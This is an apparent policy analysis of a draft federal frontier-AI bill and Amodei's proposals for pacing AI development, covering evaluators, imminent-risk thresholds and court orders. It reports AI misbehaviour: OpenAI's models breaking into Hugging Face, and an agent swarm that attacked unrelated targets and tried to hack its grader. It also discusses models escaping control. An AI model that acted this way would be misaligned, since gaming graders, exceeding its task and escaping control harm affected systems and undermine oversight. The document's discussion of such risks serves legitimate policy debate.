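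Blanks are normal in a discussion draft, but the drafters had already worked out the passages on evaluators, the court's role and state law, which critics attacked most.

### Who would be covered

The draft names Commerce as the regulator, which the framework had not specified. It keeps the framework's compute threshold of 10^25 operations and specifies that the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification all count towards it. A developer therefore could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

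Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, would be a "frontier developer". Rijo describes two tiers of developers and a $500 million revenue test, but compute alone would bring a company into the lower tier. Birch, the imaginary newcomer with no revenue, and Cedar, the small developer of open-weight models, would both be frontier developers under the draft, though the framework exempted them completely. David Sacks's complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley is therefore stronger against the draft than against the framework. How much stronger depends on what the draft would require of the lower tier. The state laws give smaller developers few duties.

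### What the evaluators would do

Outside evaluators would assess the developers and their frontier models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with Commerce, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Hashim, the draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves.

An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start when the evaluator completed its assessment, not when it noticed the danger. If the evaluator got past a model's safeguards in the first week of a two-month assessment, it could wait seven weeks to report it and still meet the deadline.

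### What "imminent" adds

To justify an order, a model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack.

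The numbers come from California's SB 53 and drew some mockery. TechSpot joked that a model causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem. This objection is weak for biological weapons, because an epidemic started with a model's help is unlikely to kill only 49 people. It is stronger for cyberattacks and escapes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without causing anything close to mass casualties, and a regulator might want a model switched off in an incident like that.

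The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as foreseeable and "material", which concerns how much the model contributes to the danger, while "imminent" concerns how soon the harm could happen. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen poses a material risk from the day of its release, but a judge might not call the risk imminent until someone was preparing to use it.

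Cimino compares the proposed power to the way urgent workplace and chemical dangers "can be addressed today". The two laws on those dangers define imminence more broadly than everyday usage does. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers a danger that could cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a risk as imminent if the injury is likely to happen before a final rule could prevent it. Each law has a slower process for other dangers, and the emergency power is for the time before that process can work.

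In the June framework, Anthropic used "imminent" only for cases in which the Agency might need a provisional remedy or a fast-tracked lawsuit. For everything else, a significant risk was enough. The draft bill made imminence a condition for any order, so a model with a serious but not imminent danger could stay on sale indefinitely.

### Taking Heron to court

Suppose Alder, the established lab, puts its model Heron on general sale on 1 February, the day after its evaluator finishes a scheduled assessment. The evaluator completes the next assessment 180 days later, on 30 July, and finds, as in the earlier example, that Heron can help people with basic laboratory training to make a pathogen. The evaluator has until 2 August to warn Commerce, by which time the public has been using Heron for six months.

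The attempt to block Heron could fail at the evaluator's report, because the evaluator must warn Commerce only if it considers the risk imminent. Alder chose this evaluator, pays it, and will need another assessment in January. The evaluator could honestly write that Heron is dangerous but that nobody is known to be planning an attack, and it would then have no duty to send the 72-hour warning. A less skilled evaluator might have missed the danger, and nothing in the draft would keep such an evaluator out of the market.

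**Commerce's petition.** If the warning arrives, Commerce must make a detailed case to the court, separate from the evaluator's, and prove the danger. Under the framework, the Agency would only have had to show that an evaluator had found significant risk, because that finding was itself a violation. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source inside the lab, so Commerce would be building a separate case from largely the same facts. It might have few experts to do this, since CAISI, its testing body, is so small. The Commerce Secretary could also choose not to sue, for example because the president admired Alder.

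This step could improve on one of the June options, under which the Agency could not have acted on a national laboratory's discovery if the evaluator had passed Heron. Under the draft, Commerce could presumably include the laboratory's results in its petition. But Cimino describes the petition as "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If the statute required that backing, the laboratory's discovery would again not be enough by itself.

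**The judge's decision on risk.** The case would go to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Alder's lawyers would focus on whether the danger is imminent. In the earlier examples, Heron creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people. Over any 45 days, the chance is about one in 8,000. That is far too high for a catastrophe of this size, but few judges would call the pandemic imminent at those odds.

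The government would have its best chance if it had caught a group using Heron to plan an attack. But it could then also arrest the group, so it would need the court order less.

**The judge's decision on harm.** Even after finding an imminent risk, the court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. A suspension would last 45 days at first. If Heron earns Alder $3 billion a year and is worth another $12 billion a year to its users, the suspension would cost Alder and the users about $1.9 billion. It would prevent 123 expected deaths, or about $1.2 billion of harm at $10 million per death. On those figures, a judge could conclude that the order did more harm than good.

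The estimated loss to users is probably too high, because many could switch to another model for six weeks. But Alder could document its lost sales to the dollar, while Commerce's estimate of the pandemic risk might be wrong by a factor of ten. A court weighing the two might give too much weight to the lost sales because it could check them.

If Commerce won, Alder would have 45 days to repair Heron before the initial suspension order ran out. In the earlier example of a direct order, adding better filters and testing them took 42 days. If this repair took more than three days longer, Commerce would have to go back to court or let Heron return unrepaired.

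The draft would work better against a model that had already escaped and was attacking other computers. Commerce could easily show that the danger was immediate, but it would also have to show that the attack might cause more than $1 billion in damage or might kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. Early in an escape, nobody may know how far the model will get, so this threshold would exclude many incidents in progress. The requirement that the danger be immediate would also exclude most large risks that depend on an unknown attacker.

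### What changed since June

| Subject | June framework | Draft bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^25, including later training | Kept |
| Outside evaluation | Regularly, starting within six months | Every 180 days | Kept |
| Evaluator standards | Published standards, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as possibilities | Registration and self-certification | Dropped |
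| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk, or missing or inadequate documents and evaluations | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Narrowed |
| Who can order a block | The Agency or a court, as legislators choose | One federal court | Narrowed |
| Effect of an evaluator's finding | Counts as a violation | Gets no deference | Narrowed |
| Rulemaking | Annual review of who is covered, and possibly a broader role | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models | Narrowed |
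| State laws displaced | Only functions that a rigorous federal law expressly takes over | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reporting and suspension of models | Widened |
| State liability law | Preserved | Preserved | Kept |

Under the draft bill, automated research, one of the framework's four risks, is no longer a reason to block a model, but other provisions deal with it.

The bill's weaker rules for evaluators are hard to explain, because Anthropic had warned of evaluator shopping in June and suggested several remedies. The framework would also have allowed action against a developer for using an unqualified evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

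Self-certification would let evaluations begin sooner than licensing would, because few evaluators exist and a licensing system takes time to set up. This is a reasonable argument for starting without licences and adding standards later, but the draft would not let Commerce add them. The framework had envisaged rules that a regulator could update, with procedural and judicial safeguards to stop officials from abusing that authority. The draft removes much of the authority but keeps the safeguards.

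Hashim reads the bill as letting only Congress strengthen the federal rules once it has passed. He calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute similarly argues that if Congress is going to displace many state laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

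Anthropic's condition for preempting state law was that the federal law match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft does not meet that condition, because it leaves out licensing, random assignment of evaluators and orders that take effect before a judge approves them. It would still override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection.

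### Would it be harder to block a model than it is today?

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". His most serious claim is that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block or restrict a frontier model.

The claim is strongest for the states. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Today, California's attorney general could ask a judge to take Heron off the market as a public nuisance, or to delay a release that broke a state law. New York's legislature could try again to ban unreasonably risky releases. The draft would prevent these actions. It preserves liability under state common law, so people harmed by a model could still sue for damages, but only after the harm had occurred.

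It is less clear that the draft would weaken the federal government. It would bar other departments, agencies and officials from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. But the order that took Fable 5 offline in June came from Commerce, which is not one of those other departments. Cimino says the proposed power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. Tech Times UK cautions that the draft does not prove the government would lose every other legal option. If Cimino is right about export controls, the fastest existing method of stopping a model would remain available, though its legal basis is doubtful.

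If the draft leaves export controls alone, it does not protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June. If it restricts them, Calvin is right about federal power as well as state power. The statute would need to be clear about whether it restricts export controls.

Existing legal routes may be hard to use, and a state's nuisance suit over Heron might well fail. The draft would give Commerce an explicit right to sue over catastrophic AI risk, specify which court would hear the case, and provide Commerce with regular reports from evaluators. A federal official with good evidence of an imminent attack would probably find it easier to get a court order than now.

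Calvin's claim is therefore right about state courts but doubtful for the federal government. The most important change may be who could bring a case. Now, any of the 50 state attorneys general could try to stop Heron in court, under any law that seemed to apply. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could do so on catastrophic-risk grounds, and the president can dismiss its Secretary. If the administration ignored a dangerous model, nobody else could ask a court to suspend it for that reason.

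Calvin also objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. This flaw is real but smaller than it sounds, because courts weigh the harm on both sides when they consider ordinary injunctions, and a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would almost certainly consider that risk. But Alder could argue that Congress had listed only one side deliberately. Adding a clause on the harm of refusing an order would fix the problem.

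### Why Anthropic might have wanted this

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government that can't enforce rules against anyone. The timing fits this explanation, because by the last edit the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and Commerce had forced it to withdraw two models.

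A company in that position and the public both have good reasons to want a judge involved, but a court can protect a developer without such a demanding test. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. He says officials already work this way, as they did with Fable 5, and that a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be much better than improvised letters. He also points out that section 13, the workplace law behind Cimino's comparison, allows a court to issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Such an order can last at most five days.

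The same approach would suit AI. Commerce could get a short-term order on the day it filed its petition, and Alder could contest it within the week. A hostile administration could still interrupt a company's business, but only for a few days before it had to produce evidence. That seems a better compromise than the draft's, provided Commerce could get the longer order without finding someone already carrying out an attack.

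Hashim, a critic of the draft, praises its provisions on security at AI companies, containment failures and automated AI research. But he considers it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the Act would license evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary act before going to court. He finds the timing especially bad, since the summer's rogue AI incidents had increased support for strong rules.

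### Anthropic's replies

Cimino answered the critics within days. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, partly because some of the company's ideas were too new to turn into legislative language. Mowshowitz was not reassured. He argued that an organisation that circulates a bill is making an opening offer, and that such a weak one suggests Anthropic would accept a bill that weak.

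Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc reported, and promised to revise it. The revision would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". Cimino also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation.

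State standards for evaluators would address part of Bullock's criticism, although developers might then face several sets of them. The phrase about shutdowns lets a state regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model, so the state can require Alder to install an off switch but cannot necessarily make Alder use it. Calvin was worried about states losing the power to compel a shutdown.

Cimino was more guarded about the court test. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but the bar should not be so high that nobody could use the power when it was needed. He promised to continue the discussion but did not commit to changing the text. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage threshold, and noted that falling below it would not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz thinks the old threshold was a political compromise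 that safety advocates no longer need to accept, because incidents such as the Hugging Face hack have made the danger concrete.

Amodei gave his own account on 7 December, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported it the next day. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that he had not read the text. He said his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the document's language on preemption was too broad. He described it as short of a formal bill and said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

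This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters in October, that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". A chief executive doesn't need to read every draft his company sends to Congress, but this one put his most important proposal into legislative language, and the offices that received it had every reason to treat it as Anthropic's view.

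Amodei's admission covers only part of the criticism. He acknowledged mistakes in the limits on states and in how his team did the work. If Anthropic changed only the preemption language, Commerce would still have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would still certify themselves. Amodei said he would personally lobby Congress and the states on AI policy over the coming months.

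## Amodei's later proposals to slow the frontier

While Anthropic's staff were preparing a draft bill weaker than the June framework, Amodei publicly asked for more than the framework did. On 12 September, 17 days before the last edit to the draft, he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. On 30 November he outlined a law that would make them do so by letting the government stop a developer from training a model as well as from releasing one.

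### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models increasingly help build their successors. He fears that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models.

Amodei's second reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The swarm did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

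The incident is good evidence that models can misbehave this way, but the timing is Amodei's guess. If AI's cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they will grow two- to sixfold in that period, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models give them plenty of material, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

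He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, since some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult.
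3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while the United States keeps its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

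### Five principles for a law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented an early outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Three of the outline's five principles strengthen parts of the June framework, and the other two go beyond it.

| Principle | June framework | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | System card at general release, risk report every six months | Assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
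| Testing and auditing | Independent evaluator, with licensing as an option | Tests by a government agency or a licensed organisation |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators get models, reports and answers to questions | Evaluators get roughly an employee's access |
| Speed limit | None | Waiting period before a new model helps build the next |
| Pacing the frontier | None | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching safety |

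The new timing for risk assessments would close much of the framework's gap on internal models, because Alder, the imaginary established lab, would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security before using it for its own research. The first assessment, at the start of training, could only be a forecast because there would be no model to test, but Alder could still check whether its security was good enough for the model it was about to build. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, whereas the June framework exempted incident reports from public records laws.

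Amodei now wants any private testers to hold a government licence, which the draft bill did not require. Licensing alone would not stop companies from choosing the most lenient tester. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well a company protects its model weights.

Embedded evaluators would see what a visiting evaluator might miss, such as how a model behaves in everyday use inside the company, where fewer cues suggest a test. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But access alone is not enough, since some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing apparently never told the agency about a dangerous 737 MAX test result. A statute would need to require embedded evaluators to report dangers to the government, and to limit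 the company's power to redact what they publish.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without human intervention or understanding. He believes AI may soon be capable of this, and that any company that did it would be acting dangerously.

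Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Suppose a company, Alder, finishes training a model, Osprey, on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, Alder could not use Osprey to develop the next model until 30 April, but its researchers could continue with its older model, Heron. If Osprey makes research 1.5 times as fast as Heron does, 60 days of work with Heron would achieve as much as 40 days with Osprey, so Alder would lose 20 days. Over six generations of models with the same speedup, it would lose 120 days.

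Detailed forecasts give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
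| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. Both also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If Congress left that phrase undefined, a company could release a series of small upgrades and never have to wait. Congress would also have to define which research counts as improving capabilities, since a better method of finding a model's mistakes can make the model both safer and more useful.

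### Who could block a model, and why

The essay widens the blocking power that Anthropic proposed in June. Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". None of the June remedies would have stopped training. He asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, which suggests that an agency would decide, although a court could still review its decisions. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge could have suspended a model, and only if the danger was imminent. It would be much easier to call Heron's one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic an unacceptable risk than an imminent danger.

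Under the fifth principle, the government would also stop a developer from training or deploying a model that passed a set level of capability unless there had been "corresponding improvements in safety and security", a phrase Deutscher quotes. Alder would then have to show that its safeguards had kept up, whereas under the June proposal the Agency could act only if there was a violation. The fifth principle is closer to how the FAA certifies aircraft, though an AI regulator would still lack accepted measures of safety.

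Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He thinks disputes over individual models are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He still supports the regulator's power to block models, because he trusts the government to judge the public interest more than he trusts the companies to do so. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than the adequacy of safeguards, but it would also slow harmless research.

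OpenAI made a similar proposal a few hours after Amodei. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's June blueprint had left the decision to release a model with its developer.

Amodei also changed his position on state law. In June, Anthropic proposed letting a rigorous federal system displace state rules on the functions it took over. He now writes that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). New York could then try again to ban unreasonably risky releases, unless Congress barred states from acting in that area. He would leave liability law intact, as Anthropic proposed in June.

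### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei calling this an experiment and a "first small step". Parekh notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

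Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January or later. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior capabilities leaders. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

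Outsiders can check little of this. They would notice a general release, but they cannot see when training starts or what Anthropic's researchers use a model for. The number of security issues means little unless they also know how serious the issues were. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, is much better placed to check. With employee-like access, evaluators could look for breaches of the 14-day rule in the company's internal records. They could report any they found, but nobody could penalise Anthropic for ending a voluntary experiment.

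The six-week delay to the next model may also matter less than it sounds. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, however, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

### Is the plan too weak?

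Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China would allow.

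Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Readers who reject the last claim will not find the rest of his argument persuasive.

Gould and Bostock's criticism is harder to dismiss because it uses Amodei's own standard. He wants an extra year or two, and a 60-day wait would provide about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because they estimate that each extra day adds less delay than the one before. The regulator could lengthen the wait that much, or block a model altogether under the fifth principle, so the plan could in theory provide a year. But the regulator would have to choose to use these powers, and companies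 would press it not to.

### Is it self-serving or bad for the United States?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the essay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In June, Scientific American had already described sceptics who saw the company's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy, partly because the warnings came days after it confidentially filed to go public. The November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", although OpenAI's were similar (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

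A share price is weak evidence of motives. Who the waiting period would burden is better evidence, and it would burden the leading company most, because that company has the strongest model to leave idle. A rival two months behind could use the time to catch up. However, Anthropic's choice of 14 days for itself supports the sceptics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between 14 and 60 days to competition and pressure from investors. A company that waited 60 days alone would lose ground to rivals that did not. That is a good reason to want a law, but it also shows how little voluntary restraint can achieve.

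The objection about China is stronger. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited, a delay of 126 days would use up about 35% to 70% of that lead. Amodei's answer is to slow China too, and he supports three bills on chips, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tighter chip controls might preserve the lead, but their effect is uncertain, while the wait would start to reduce the lead at once. The case for a short wait is still good if the alternative is a model that its developer cannot control. A wait of six months or more would be much harder to justify without an agreement with China.

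### The outlook in Congress

Democrats will have majorities in both houses when the new Congress convenes in January. Senator Bernie Sanders says AI was a major issue in the midterm elections. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It also quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports.

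Winning the majority does not give Democrats enough votes to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. President Trump has asked for a light-touch national law that preempts state rules, nearly the opposite of Amodei's federal floor. His administration already has some influence over model releases without a statute. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's unpublished testing framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models.

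The key committees are Senate Commerce, which planned over the summer to take up frontier AI legislation, and House Energy and Commerce, which has the FRONTIER Act before it. Democrats will chair both committees from January. Neither is known to have scheduled a vote on a bill based on Amodei's five principles.

Mandatory testing and incident reporting have the best prospects, because the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, already includes versions of them. The waiting period has no known sponsor and would have to compete with Representative Greg Casar's plan to ban recursive self-improvement. It might appeal to members of Congress who find a ban too drastic, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
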